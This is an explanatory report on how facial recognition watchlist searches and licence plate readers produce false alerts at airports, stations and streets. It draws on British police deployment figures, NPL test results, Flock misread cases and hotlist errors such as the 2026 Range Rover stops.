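A watchlist search can use the same algorithm as a boarding gate, but the people it scans haven't claimed an identity. At a gate, the traveller presents a passport or appears on the day's passenger list, and the system checks whether their face matches. A watchlist search compares photographs of wanted people with every passer-by, almost none of whom are on a list.

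People in public areas may not know that their faces are being checked against a watchlist. British police put up signs, but Garbett (2026), in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, describes cameras outside stations and shopping centres that had people in view before they could read a sign. Zoë Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly, wants the police to stop using the technology.

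A false match is also harder to resolve in a public area than at a gate, because the person has presented no document and an officer may have to stop them to check their identity.

### How false matches grow with the list

Suppose that a stranger's face has a probability FMR of falsely matching any one photograph on the list. The probability that it doesn't match that photograph is 1 − FMR. If the comparisons are independent of one another, the probability that it matches none of $N$ photographs is $(1-\text{FMR})^N$. The share of unlisted people who trigger at least one match is therefore

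$$\text{FPIR} = 1-(1-\text{FMR})^N$$

With an FMR of one in a million and a watchlist of 10,000 people, the formula gives a 0.995% chance that a passer-by who isn't on the list would trigger a match. At the example airport, that would mean roughly 1,000 false alerts a day. If one listed person came through each day, at most about one alert in 1,000 would be correct.

Real watchlists violate the independence assumption in two ways, with opposing effects. If a list holds three photographs of the same man, a stranger who resembles one of them probably resembles the others too. False matches are then concentrated among fewer people, so the formula overstates how many passers-by trigger an alert. But a police list may consist largely of young men, and a young man resembles its entries far more than a random person would. His FMR is higher than the published average, while an elderly woman's is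 close to zero. The formula can therefore give a reasonable total for the crowd but a badly wrong estimate of the risk to any one person.

The best public test of these rates in Britain comes from the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the national measurement institute. In July and August 2022, it sent volunteers through the crowd at five police deployments, four in London and one in Cardiff, and later compared the footage with watchlists. Immigration Enforcement's *Live Facial Recognition Policy Document* (2026) reports that at a threshold of 0.60, the system found 89% of the listed volunteers. The system falsely flagged one unlisted person in 6,000 with a list of 10,000 images, and one in 60,000 with a list of 1,000.

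Those figures imply an FMR of about one in 60 million, far lower than the one in a million used above. The table applies the formula to the example airport's 100,000 daily travellers. The one-in-a-billion row is hypothetical.

| FMR | List of 1,000 | List of 10,000 | List of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 100 false alerts a day | 995 | about 63,000 |
| 1 in 60 million (NPL, threshold 0.60) | 1.7 | 17 | about 1,650 |
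| 1 in a billion | 0.1 | 1 | 100 |

Immigration Enforcement, the Home Office command that wrote the policy, advises its staff that the number of false alerts depends greatly on how many people pass the camera and "to a lesser extent" on the size of the watchlist. The National Physical Laboratory's results contradict this, because a watchlist ten times as long produced ten times as many false alerts, the same increase that ten times as many passers-by would produce.

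### What a stricter threshold costs

The NPL found no false positives at a threshold of 0.64, which Immigration Enforcement has adopted. This stricter threshold must miss at least as many listed people as 0.60 does, but the policy gives the detection rate only for 0.60.

Suppose, for illustration, that the stricter setting lowers detection from 89% to 80% and that one listed person passes through the example airport each day. The system would miss about 73 listed people a year instead of 40, but with a list of 10,000 it would also produce up to 6,000 fewer false alerts a year. That trade-off seems worthwhile for a list of people who have skipped a court date. For a short list of people suspected of planning an attack, an airport might well prefer the looser setting and pay staff to sort through the alerts.

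Many misses occur before the match threshold matters, when the system fails to detect a face. The NPL found that the system detected people under 20 less often, which it attributed partly to their age and partly to their height, since taller people hid them in a crowd. Immigration Enforcement advises mounting cameras much lower than ordinary CCTV to capture faces straight on, and says that a typical two-megapixel camera can handle three or four people side by side. An airport therefore can't expect good results from adding face matching software to the cameras already on its concourse ceilings.

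Immigration Enforcement measures detection at the start of a deployment by having officers and staff on a test list walk past the camera. Those volunteers have no reason to look down or turn back when they see the sign, as a fugitive might.

### Results from British streets and stations

London's Metropolitan Police uses live facial recognition more than any other British force. According to the force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), its cameras scanned more than three million faces between September 2024 and September 2025, and the deployments led to 962 arrests. Ten people triggered false alerts. Officers didn't stop four of them, spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each, and arrested none. According to a briefing by POST, Parliament's science office, the system raised 2,077 alerts in all, of which 2,067 were correct.

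Garbett counts 231 deployments in 2025, up from three in 2020. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* (2026) reports 1.7 million scans in London in the first four months of 2026 and 44 resulting arrests. That arrest figure is hard to reconcile with the Met's running total, which was just over 1,400 in October 2025. Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026) puts the total at about 2,500 by May 2026.

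Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) lists every session from October 2025 to early July 2026, including two at Manchester Airport. In total, the sessions recorded about 678,000 faces and 263 alerts, two of them false. Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology, reports in *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) that a British Transport Police trial at London railway stations produced no correct alerts and one false one from more than 330,000 scans.

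| Place and period | Faces | Alerts | False alerts | False alerts per face | Share of alerts that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London streets, Sept 2024 to Sept 2025 | over 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | 1 in 300,000 | 0.5% |
| Greater Manchester, Oct 2025 to July 2026 | about 678,000 | 263 | 2 | 1 in 340,000 | 0.8% |
| London railway stations, to June 2026 | over 330,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 in 330,000 | 100% |

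### Two ways to state the same error

The police quote false alerts as a share of all faces scanned, which is 0.0003% for the Met, while critics quote them as a share of all alerts, so both can be right. South West Londoner, a local news site, reports that the share of alerts that were false fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025 in the Met's deployment records.

The railway trial's false alert rate per face was almost the same as the Met's, but its only alert was wrong. The difference comes from the base rate. The Met's cameras correctly flagged about one passer-by in 1,450, while the station cameras flagged no listed person among 330,000 travellers. One alert is too few to measure well either the trial's false alert rate per face or the share of its alerts that are wrong.

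A passer-by who wants to know the risk of being wrongly flagged needs the rate per face, while an officer responding to an alert needs the share of alerts that are wrong. The fall in that share from 87.5% to 0.56% doesn't measure how much the software improved, because the share would also have fallen if the police had chosen places where more people on the watchlist walk past.

For an airport, the Met's field rate of one false alert per 300,000 faces is much better than the rate of about one in 100 that follows from an FMR of one in a million and a list of 10,000. At the field rate, the example airport would get a false alert about every three days. If one listed person passed through each day and the system detected 90% of listed people, nearly three alerts in four would be correct. There are reasons to be careful with the field rate, though. POST gives the Met's threshold as 0.60, and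 at that threshold the NPL's rate for a list of 10,000 would have produced about 500 false alerts among three million faces, fifty times as many as the Met reported. The software may have improved since 2022, the Met may have used a stricter threshold at some deployments, or officers may have recorded some false alerts as correct.

The Manchester register shows roughly how much this last possibility could matter. It classes 11 of the 263 alerts as true but unconfirmed. Immigration Enforcement counts an alert as confirmed only after officers have spoken to the person. If all 11 were wrong, the false share would rise from 0.8% to about 5%, which is still low.

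Neither side's error rate covers people whom the system matched correctly but the police had no reason to hold. Garbett counts 925 people in 2025 whom officers stopped after an alert but took no further action against, compared with 1,130 arrests. Big Brother Watch (2025) objects that most people flagged in the Met's report were not wanted for arrest. Some were on the list so that officers could check they were complying with court-imposed conditions. In one such check, the Met found a registered sex offender using a private browser that his court order prohibited, and he went to prison.

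A check prompted by a watchlist match can be legitimate and still turn up nothing, and at an airport it can cause a traveller to miss a flight. Operators should therefore count checks that turn up nothing separately from false alerts, especially because a correct match to a wrong or outdated watchlist entry is recorded as a success.

### Who the false alerts fall on

Eight of the Met's ten false alerts involved Black people. The force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*.

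Ten false alerts is a small sample, but eight of them involved Black people, which is a lopsided result. If 40% of the people scanned had been Black, chance alone would have produced eight or more such alerts only about once in 80 tries. On this simple test, the imbalance stops being statistically significant only if about half of those scanned were Black. About one in seven London residents is Black. Garbett finds that the Met deploys disproportionately in areas with more Black, Asian and mixed-ethnicity residents than the London average, so the share among those scanned was probably higher than one in seven, but this does not show that it was close to half.

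A biased algorithm is only one possible cause of racial disparities in false alerts. False matches tend to pair people who look alike, so a watchlist with many young Black men on it will produce more false alerts among young Black passers-by even if the software treats all groups equally. The effect on the person stopped is the same, but the police should identify the cause, because new software won't correct a disparity that comes from the list or the choice of location.

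The NPL found no statistically significant difference by race or gender in how often the system detected listed people at a threshold of 0.60, or in false positives at 0.60, 0.62 or 0.64. Immigration Enforcement concludes from the detection results that the system "is not biased towards any race or gender". That claim is stronger than the test can support, particularly about false positives, which were so few that the test could have missed even a large difference between groups.

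POST reports worse results for another face recognition system that British police use. In 2025 tests, 9.9% of searches for Black women returned false positives at a threshold of 0.8. The higher threshold doesn't make that system stricter, because each developer's software scores similarity on its own scale. For the same reason, a threshold that an airport copies from another supplier's system is meaningless.

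### Deployments at an airport and a ferry port

Greater Manchester Police ran face recognition at Manchester Airport on 14 and 15 January 2026, for about six hours each day. The system checked 25,716 faces against a watchlist of roughly 9,200 people and raised two alerts, both correct. One led to an arrest, and police took no action on the other.

This evidence comes directly from airports, but there is very little of it. Zero false alerts among 25,716 faces is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as one in 8,600, which would mean about 12 false alerts a day at the example airport. The base rate of listed people is just as uncertain. The airport cameras flagged one person in about 13,000, compared with one in 2,600 across the whole register. Listed people may therefore be rarer in terminals than in city centres, but two alerts are too few to establish that.

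Immigration Enforcement has tested the technology at Holyhead, the Welsh port for ferries from Dublin. The Detail's *Irish officials warned before mass facial recognition scans on Dublin–Holyhead route* reports that it chose Holyhead after intelligence suggested that people were returning there in breach of deportation orders. The Home Office's *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* (2026), which also covers February 2026, lists results that total 10,264 faces, two correct alerts and no false ones at a threshold of 0.64. One of the alerts led to an arrest. The February entries also show two arrests in sessions with no alerts, so officers either acted on something else or filled in the log wrongly.

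The watchlist grew from 1,942 people in early November to 6,535 in February. At a fixed threshold, that more than triples the expected rate of false alerts.

The Home Office's *Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2025) for the trial acknowledges that a false match may lead officers to stop or arrest someone. It rates misidentification as high in impact and low in likelihood, with a severity score of 16 out of 25, then lowers the score to 12 because Home Office specialists verified the technology and South Wales Police tested it for accuracy. This reasoning is weak because testing software measures its error rate but does not reduce it. The human checks described in the assessment offer better protection. A police operator compares the two images before passing on an alert, and immigration officers can then check the person's records and take fingerprints. The value of the operator's comparison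 depends on how well people can tell similar faces apart.

The "low" likelihood is believable for the port in the Holyhead assessment, where about 300 foot passengers a day were expected. Even at the looser threshold of 0.60, the NPL's results imply one false alert every 100 days there with a list of 2,000, but more than three a day at the example airport. Anyone who copies the assessment for an airport should therefore redo the likelihood score. The official ceiling should also be reconsidered for an airport, because Immigration Enforcement accepts up to one false alert per 1,000 people, which would be 100 a day at the example airport.

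The Home Office's *Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2026) adds people wanted for immigration-related crimes to a watchlist of people with deportation orders. It excludes anyone under 18 and provides for staff to check a sample of 100 records before each deployment. POST expects Immigration Enforcement to expand its use of face recognition at British ports.

### Proposals to search air travellers

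Britain's planned contactless passport gates would search a closed gallery, although they are sometimes discussed as part of the same trend. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, citing British press reports, says the gallery would hold photographs of the British passengers arriving that day, and that the gates would be introduced first at Birmingham and East Midlands airports. A traveller whom the gate didn't recognise would scan a passport and, if that failed, see an officer. A non-match would not make anyone a suspect. The same cameras could be used for a watchlist search, but that would be a separate decision, and its errors would pose a very different problem.

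As of May 2025, the US TSA's checkpoint programme did not use face recognition to look for terrorism suspects. The Washington Times (2025) reports that this surprised Beth Williams, the remaining member of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. She urged the TSA to study whether it could add terrorist watchlist data to the face checks. Her argument was partly about public confidence, since travellers may accept the intrusion because they believe it helps find such suspects.

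A study is a reasonable request, but the existing system's accuracy doesn't settle the question. The same report gives a false positive rate of 3 per 1,000 for the TSA's search of expected passengers. If the agency searched an open watchlist at that rate, the example airport would get 300 false alerts a day. A stricter threshold would reduce them, and because checkpoint photographs are good, it might only modestly increase the number of people missed. Still, a list of a million faces would need an FMR of about one in a hundred billion to keep false alerts to one a day.

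The gain would also be smaller than it first appears, because Secure Flight already checks passengers' names against watchlists. A face search would mostly help catch suspects whom the name check misses because they travel under another identity. These may be the most dangerous people on the list. The agency would need usable photographs of them, so the study should begin by counting how many the agency has.

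### The security case and the objections

The police argue that live face recognition finds people whom ordinary policing has missed. More than a quarter of the Metropolitan Police's 962 arrests involved violence against women and girls. At the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival, officers arrested a man wanted by the courts for nearly ten years. In the force's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, its commissioner, Mark Rowley, calls the technology one of the biggest breakthroughs for policing. He puts false alerts at 12 among more than three million faces the previous year. Home Office research that POST cites found 64% of the public in favour of police face recognition and 11% against.

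Garbett objects that scanning everyone reverses the presumption of innocence, because it treats people going about their business as possible offenders. She adds that no statute specifically authorises the practice, that children appear on police lists, and that most arrests are for theft. The court rejected the claim that the Met acted unlawfully, but its ruling does not settle whether Parliament should set limits.

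The case behind that ruling began with a false alert. Shaun Thompson, who brought the challenge, says that officers held him for 30 minutes, demanded his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest although he had shown them several identity documents, according to South West Londoner. His account suggests that the Met's later figure of under five minutes per stop can understate the harm of a false alert, because the length of a stop depends on whether the officers believe the person they have stopped.

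The Met told Garbett it couldn't say how many officers its deployments used, and the Mayor said nobody collates the costs. Without those numbers, neither side can compare the 1,130 arrests in a year with what the same officers would have achieved by visiting known addresses.

The objection that people cannot choose to avoid the cameras is stronger at an airport than on a street. A pedestrian who sees the sign in time can take another road, but a passenger coming off a plane has only one way out. The security case for the cameras is weaker wherever officers already check passports against lists of wanted people. Holyhead is unusual because travellers from Ireland face no routine passport control there, so the cameras fill a gap. At Manchester Airport, a passport check might also have caught the person whom police arrested in January. Police could find out how much the cameras add by recording,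 for every airport arrest, whether the person's passport or booking had already raised an alert.

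## How license plate readers misread plates

A police plate reader checks every passing vehicle against a list, much as a watchlist camera checks faces, and very few of the vehicles are on the list. Matching plates should be easier than matching faces, because a plate has a few large characters from a known alphabet and a computer can test whether two strings are identical. Errors arise when the software converts a photograph into a string, and when the matching rule accepts strings that aren't identical.

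Airport police use the same license plate readers as city forces. The Dallas-Fort Worth airport police had 18 readers from Flock Safety, the leading US supplier, in September 2025, according to *Dallas-Fort Worth Airport Department Of Public Safety*, an entry in Atlas of Surveillance, a public database of police technology. Another entry, *Huntsville Airport Police Department*, lists two Flock readers at the Alabama airport in June 2025, with plate data stored for 30 days. Neither entry gives error rates, so the measurements in this section come from city streets.

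### From the trigger to the string

If the trigger fails to fire, or a car follows too closely behind a lorry, the reader records nothing. Techdirt's *California Town Says Flock Cameras Misread License Plates 71% Of The Time* reports that vehicles driven by suspects in Roseville, California, passed through the city's network at least twice without producing a usable plate photograph. As with walk-through face matching, finding such gaps requires an independent count, such as the number of times a barrier opened.

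The camera then has to take a sharp picture. A car at 60 miles per hour moves 27 millimetres in a thousandth of a second, and the strokes of a plate character are about 10 millimetres wide. At a car park barrier, a car at 5 miles per hour moves about two millimetres in the same time.

Jon Polly, a security consultant quoted in Security Management's *Clocking Flock*, says purpose-built readers can work at up to 200 miles per hour, while Flock's more ordinary cameras depend heavily on light and weather and lose accuracy at speed. SlashGear's *Flock Cameras Capture A Whole Lot More Than Your License Plate Number* says the standard Flock camera can work at over 60 miles per hour across two lanes. They may both be right, because a camera can photograph a car at that speed and still blur its plate. An airport should test the readers on its approach road separately from those at its kerbs and car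 parks, where traffic is slow.

Light can cause misreads at any vehicle speed. Plates reflect light back towards its source, which helps cameras with an infrared flash read them at night, but the reflection can also wash out the characters. Low sun can wash them out too, and dirt or a tinted cover can hide part of a character.

Next, the software finds the plate within the picture and cuts it out. If the cut is too tight, or a frame covers the edge, the first or last character is lost. The software can also mistake a phone number on the side of a van for a plate. Techdirt reports that Roseville's system apparently guessed at plates it had only partly captured instead of discarding them.

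The best-known errors are misread characters. The Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026) lists 0 and O, and 2 and 7, as commonly confused pairs. Roseville's records also show confusion between 2 and 3 and between N and V. Cameras there read a 9 on one man's plate as an 8 at least six times, and each misread matched a wanted vehicle. Davis Vanguard's *Roseville Police Find Flock Cameras Misread 71% of License Plate Alerts* (2026) reports that the alerts continued after he agreed to remove a plate cover that officials suspected of causing them. A plate's lettering and the camera angle stay the same from trip to trip, so one driver can have repeated misreads while most have none.

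Small or stacked characters are even harder to read. Some plates stack two letters one above the other, and software designed to read a single row may skip them or put them in the wrong order. *How Flock Cameras Wrongly Tracked Me for Days Over 'Stolen' Plates* (Feder, 2026) describes New Jersey's plates for car manufacturers, which have two digits in much smaller type than the rest.

The reader must also identify the state or country that issued the plate, because two states can issue the same string. The state's name is usually in small print that a dealer's frame can cover. In 2021, IPVM, a research firm that tests security equipment, found that Flock's readers got the state wrong in about one read in ten, according to Techdirt. IPVM says Flock has since blocked it from buying products, which makes it hard for outsiders to check whether newer versions do better. At that error rate, a system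 that requires the state to match misses about a tenth of listed vehicles. Ignoring the state avoids those misses, but a local car can then match a stolen plate from anywhere in the country.

Temporary plates can cause similar errors. In 2023, a reader in Sedgwick County, Kansas, failed to distinguish a temporary plate from a permanent one, and deputies detained an innocent couple at gunpoint.

Foreign plates have unfamiliar typefaces and spacing. *On the Cross-dataset Generalization in License Plate Recognition* (Laroca, Cardoso and colleagues, 2022) tested 12 character recognition models on nine public collections of plate images. On most collections, the models performed significantly worse when they had been trained only on the others. An airport near a border should therefore ask for results on the neighbouring country's plates.

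Software can sometimes make plates in poor images readable. In *Toward Advancing License Plate Super-Resolution in Real-World Scenarios* (Nascimento, Lima and colleagues, 2025), a leading recognition model read under 2% of plates correctly from low-resolution images. Reconstructing a sharper image raised this to about 31%, and combining five images of each vehicle raised it to about 45%. The model still misread more than half the plates, and a wrong character in a reconstructed image can look clear to an officer. Such images may help an investigator narrow a search, but they are a poor basis for stopping a vehicle.

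Before comparing the string with the hotlist, the system can check how confident the software is in each character. In The Drive's *Flock's CEO Finally Faced Me After My Wrongful Stop*, Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, says that if the software is 99% confident of four characters on a five-character plate and 80% confident of the last, the company stores the image but sends no alert. He would not say what the threshold is.

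This rule should stop many alerts from blurred plates, but it would also miss some stolen cars with dirty plates. It does not stop errors that the software makes with high confidence, and a misread that recurs six times on the same plate may well be one of them.

### From misreads to false alerts

Most misreads never reach a police officer, because the wrong string usually isn't on the hotlist. Joel Feder, the motoring journalist who interviewed Langley, pointed out that a 1% error rate on Flock's 20 billion reads a month would mean 200 million errors. Langley answered that drivers should worry about the false positive rate instead. He is right that the two differ. Let $m$ be the misread rate and $q$ the chance that a wrong string is on the hotlist. Then, if the system accepts only identical strings,

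$$\text{false alerts} \approx \text{reads} \times m \times q$$

At the example airport, a 1% misread rate on 40,000 daily reads gives 400 misreads a day. If $q$ is 0.2%, these misreads produce about 0.8 false alerts a day, or one per 50,000 vehicles. With four listed vehicles passing each day, about 83% of alerts would then be correct, compared with 8% under the earlier assumption of a false alert rate of one in 1,000.

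The weak point of this estimate is $q$. Its value here is invented, and operators seldom know the real one. It is higher when the hotlist is longer or when the system ignores the issuing state. At a $q$ of 1%, the same cameras would raise four false alerts a day, and only half of all alerts would be correct. An airport could estimate $q$ by altering one commonly confused character in each of a large sample of real plates and counting how many of the altered strings are on its hotlist.

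### Exact, partial and fuzzy matching

Exact matching raises an alert only when every character matches. Partial matching accepts a plate that contains the listed characters even if it has others. Fuzzy matching accepts a plate that differs from the list entry by a likely misread, such as an O in place of a 0.

Police have good reasons to want loose matching rules. A witness to a hit-and-run may remember only half the plate, and a strict rule will miss a stolen car whenever the reader gets one character wrong. The Institute for Justice reports that some officers have in effect done fuzzy matching by hand, entering several variations of one plate to allow for such errors.

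Flock's alerts use partial matching. Police stopped Feder's car, which had the plate 34 10 DTM, because someone had entered another car's plate on the list as 34 DTM. Schneier on Security's *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* (2026) quotes a company spokesman as saying that the system would have raised the alert even if the 10 had been full size, because police want to know whenever the characters they entered appear. A list entry with two digits missing covers 100 plates.

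Loose matching raises $q$, since more strings now count as being on the list. It also creates a second and much larger source of false alerts, because a plate that the camera reads perfectly can now match someone else's entry. Suppose that a fuzzy rule accepts three look-alike strings for each plate, and that each has the same 0.2% chance of being on the hotlist:

| Source of false alerts at the example airport | Exact matching | Fuzzy matching |
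|---|---|---|
| 400 misread plates a day | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| 39,600 correctly read plates a day | 0 | about 238 |
| Total | 0.8 | about 241 |

The fuzzy rule produces about 300 times as many false alerts. This ratio doesn't depend on $q$, because $q$ multiplies every number in the table. A better camera would hardly help, since nearly all the fuzzy rule's false alerts come from plates that the camera read correctly.

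Fuzzy matching would let the airport catch a few more listed vehicles. If four pass each day and the misread rate is 1%, exact matching misses about one listed vehicle every 25 days because of a misread. Over those 25 days, fuzzy matching could recover at most that one vehicle, and it would produce about 6,000 extra false alerts.

Fuzzy matching raises far too many false alerts to be worth using on a national list of stolen cars, but it can be worth using on a very short list. If the full hotlist held 100,000 plates, a separate list of ten, such as one for child abductions, would raise a false alert from fuzzy matching about once every six weeks. Airport police should therefore choose the matching rule for each list separately and put an expiry date on any partial entry.

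The least specific searches use a car's appearance instead of its plate number. In November 2025, San Diego police searched Flock's records for a red Alfa Romeo after an attempted carjacking. They found a different red Alfa Romeo, which had been five miles away at the time, and arrested all three people in it. One of them spent nearly a month in jail. Colour and model can help an officer reject a false plate match, but they can't identify one car among many of the same kind.

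### What the published figures count

Flock has claimed accuracy rates from 93% to 99% at various times, according to Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right*. The rates differ partly because they are based on counts of different things.

| Figure | Out of all | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| over 96% correct | characters, in optimal conditions | Flock |
| 93% captured accurately | plates that pass the camera | Flock |
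| 99% success | reads, as Feder interprets it | Flock |
| 9 per million inaccurate | alerts sent to police | Flock |
| about 10% with the wrong state | reads in a 2021 test | IPVM |
| 71% misread | 1,427 stolen-vehicle and felony alerts | Roseville Police Department |

If software has a 96% chance of reading each character correctly, independently of the others, it will read a whole seven-character plate correctly only about 75% of the time. The real share is probably higher because errors tend to cluster in bad images. If errors were independent, the software would need to get about 99.86% of characters right to read 99% of plates correctly.

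The 93% figure can also lead people to overestimate misreads, because the missing 7% may include plates that the camera never captured, and those produce no reading. The Institute for Justice, which represents residents suing two cities over their readers, may therefore be overestimating when it infers from the figure that Flock makes over a billion inaccurate readings a month.

Roseville's figure is the most informative for an airport because it covers the alerts that officers receive. The police reviewed 1,427 alerts from 2023 and 2024, about two a day, and found that 1,011 were misreads and 416 were correct matches. The department says none of the misreads led to a stop or an arrest, because staff compare the photograph with the hotlist entry before anyone acts.

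Headlines that said Flock misreads plates 71% of the time were wrong, because the 71% is a share of alerts, not of all plates read. Calculating a misread rate from these numbers would also require knowing how many plates the cameras read and how long the hotlist was. With the example airport's base rate, a misread rate of 11% would produce Roseville's mix of right and wrong alerts if $q$ were 0.2%, and a misread rate of 2.4% would produce the same mix if $q$ were 1%.

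Flock blames Roseville's installation, which used older cameras mounted higher and farther from traffic than the company recommends. This is plausible, since doubling the distance halves the number of pixels across each character. Flock also points out that the cameras photograph only the rear of vehicles, which the city chose to avoid recording faces. The cameras therefore can't check the front plate, though many US states don't require one. Flock says performance has since improved significantly, but the police dispute this. Whoever is to blame, Roseville's experience is a reason for caution at airports that mount cameras high on gantries.

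The figure of nine inaccurate alerts per million is the hardest to believe, and Security Management could not verify it. In the interview with Feder, Langley said officers question even fewer alerts, under one in a million. At nine per million, it would take about 112 million alerts to produce the 1,011 misreads that Roseville found among 1,427 alerts. Flock probably counts only the alerts that officers report as wrong. An officer who sees that the plate doesn't match and drives on probably reports nothing, so Flock would count that alert as accurate. To measure the actual error rate, an airport has to check every alert, as Roseville did, or a random sample of them.

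Oakland's 293 license plate readers made more than 638 million reads in 2025, according to SlashGear. Guessing Headlights' *Oakland Police Swamped by Over One Million Camera Alerts* cites a police document showing that they raised over 1.09 million hotlist alerts, more than 620,000 of them for stolen vehicles or plates. That is nearly 3,000 alerts a day, or about one for every 585 reads. Officers left some stolen-vehicle alerts switched off, so the system missed those cars even when it read their plates correctly.

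These totals don't show how many alerts were correct. They also include a new alert each time the same car passes another camera, so one stolen car can account for dozens of alerts. 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* reports that Los Angeles's police inspector general counted each plate only once and found 5,911 plates that triggered alerts in a two-month period with 210.5 million reads. At Oakland's rate, the example airport would get 68 alerts a day, but an airport whose vehicles each pass one camera should expect fewer.

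### What a misread costs at an airport

A false hotlist alert on an approach road can lead armed officers to surround a family's car. In its first count, the Institute for Justice found 27 cases since 2018 in which police stopped or arrested innocent people after an error involving a fixed plate reader. About a third of the cases resulted from machine errors and the rest from human errors, including wrong list entries. In nearly two-thirds of the cases, officers drew their guns before realising the mistake. That share is probably higher than for such stops in general, because the Institute drew on media reports and court records, which are more likely to include dramatic stops. The count also almost certainly misses some cases.

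Airport staff also have little time to check an alert. At 30 miles per hour, a car reaches a terminal one kilometre past the plate reader in about 75 seconds. Roseville's police complained of delayed alerts, and with a two-minute delay, the car would reach the kerb before anyone looked at the photograph. Placing the plate reader farther out gives staff more time, but it may then read some cars that never enter the airport.

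A misread in a car park typically costs money and delays the driver by a few minutes. The system cannot match the car's entry record to its exit record, so the driver waits at the barrier while an attendant looks up the car. If 8,000 cars a day park at the example airport, and the readers misread 1% of plates at each end independently, about 160 drivers a day will have this problem. If both readers make the same error, such as reading a 9 as an 8, the records still match and the misread does no harm.

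Fuzzy matching works well in airport car parks because a departing car is almost certainly one of the few thousand inside, so the closest plate on the list of parked cars is usually the right one. The same software setting can therefore be right for the parking system even though it gives a police control room large numbers of false alerts.

The National Academies also describe airports that use plate readers to bill commercial vehicles for using pick-up and drop-off zones. A misread can cause the airport to charge a taxi firm for a trip it never made, and the firm may not notice one wrong line on a monthly invoice. Some access systems also use transponders, which give the airport a second record to compare with the plate reading.

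At a vehicle gate to a restricted area, the list shows which vehicles may enter, so a misread usually keeps out an authorised vehicle. With 500 authorised entries a day and a 1% misread rate, guards would handle about five such refusals a day, one of which might be an ambulance. A misread will rarely admit an unauthorised vehicle, because the misread plate would have to match another on a short list, but fuzzy matching makes such a match more likely. The gate should therefore require an exact match and have a guard who can open it by hand.

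Even a plate reader that made no errors couldn't secure such a gate by itself, because anyone can copy an authorised vehicle's plate and the camera will read the copy correctly. The gate has to rely on the driver's badge for security, with the plate as an additional check.

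## Errors in hotlists and watchlists

A plate reader can read a license plate correctly and still lead police to stop the wrong car if the hotlist entry is wrong. Passenger watchlists can contain similar errors, and better cameras can't correct either list.

### From theft report to alert

Most American hotlists draw on the National Crime Information Center (NCIC), an FBI database of wanted people and stolen property. The local police force that takes a theft report creates the entry. The FBI then sends the list to other forces, as Flock explained to the digital rights group EFF. Each force chooses which categories its plate readers check, such as stolen vehicles or missing persons. The readers work from a copy of the list, and the FBI doesn't see the alerts they generate.

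Removing an entry is the job of the force that made it. That force has to cancel the record when it recovers the car, and the cancellation has to reach every copy. An entry can go wrong at any point along the way:

| Fault | Effect at the camera | Who has to correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete plate | other cars match the entry | the force that made the entry |
| State or vehicle type missing or ignored | a car matches another state's plate | that force, or whoever sets the matching rule |
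| Recovered vehicle not removed | the owner or a new driver triggers an alert | the force that made the entry |
| Delayed update | a cancelled entry still triggers alerts | whoever refreshes the local copy |
| False theft report | a lawful driver triggers an alert | the person or company that reported the theft, then the police |
| Mistaken identity | the wrong person's car triggers an alert | the force looking for the suspect |

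A delayed hotlist update can cause a wrongful stop even when everyone has completed the paperwork. If an airport refreshes its copy of the hotlist every 12 hours, an owner who collects a recovered car just after a refresh may trigger alerts until the next one.

Mistaken identity can be harder to undo. Atlanta Black Star's *These Black Drivers Were the Victims of Traumatic Police Encounters* (2024) describes a woman named Horne whom police detained for about 15 minutes while looking for an attempted murder suspect with the same surname. In Colorado, police repeatedly stopped a driver named Dausman because of an error by Gilpin County. According to Gadget Review's *Database Error Leaves Colorado Driver Facing Repeated Police Stops*, the county couldn't correct the error without the real suspect's identity, which investigators were withholding.

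Wrong entries also cause a disproportionate share of alerts, because innocent people drive openly, while thieves often hide or dismantle cars. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 entries on a hotlist are wrong. If each of those 10 drivers passes a plate reader every day and each stolen car passes one every 100 days, the wrong entries produce 10 alerts a day and the other 990 produce about 10. The wrong entries, which are 1% of the list, then cause about half the alerts.

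### The Range Rover stops of 2026

The incomplete entry behind Feder's stop, 34 DTM, led police in two states to go after the wrong cars in the summer of 2026. The full plate number was 34 03 DTM, a New Jersey manufacturer plate lost from a Jaguar Land Rover fleet vehicle during a photo shoot in Los Angeles. The company reported the loss, and on 24 June the plate was entered into NCIC without its small middle digits.

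The database listed the plate as stolen. Feder explains in *I Reported on Flock's Cameras. Now I'm One of the System's Mistakes* that police file lost plates as stolen because anyone who finds one could put it on another car. He was first told that the Los Angeles police had made the entry, but later traced it to a county sheriff's station in the Malibu area.

Feder was then testing a Range Rover with the plate 34 10 DTM in Plymouth, Minnesota. Police there had looked for the car after an earlier alert, but Feder was keeping it in his garage. On 28 June, another alert led them to a department store car park, where four police cars boxed him in as he and his wife were leaving. The officers had their hands on their guns. They patted him down and questioned the couple separately.

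Plymouth Police Department's *Incident Report* (2026) says that after the alert, an officer looked up New Jersey plate 34DTM in NCIC and found it listed as a lost manufacturer's plate. That check could only confirm the mistake, because he searched for the characters in the alert. A search for the full plate, including the 10 clearly visible in the alert's photograph, would probably have found nothing.

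The police ran the car's vehicle identification number (VIN), which came back clean, but they needed a call to Jaguar Land Rover's fleet manager to explain the plate. The incident lasted 80 minutes. An officer told Feder that police were tracking four other cars with similar plates around Minnesota that week. The officer also advised Feder to drive straight home, because police in another town might stop him again, perhaps with guns drawn.

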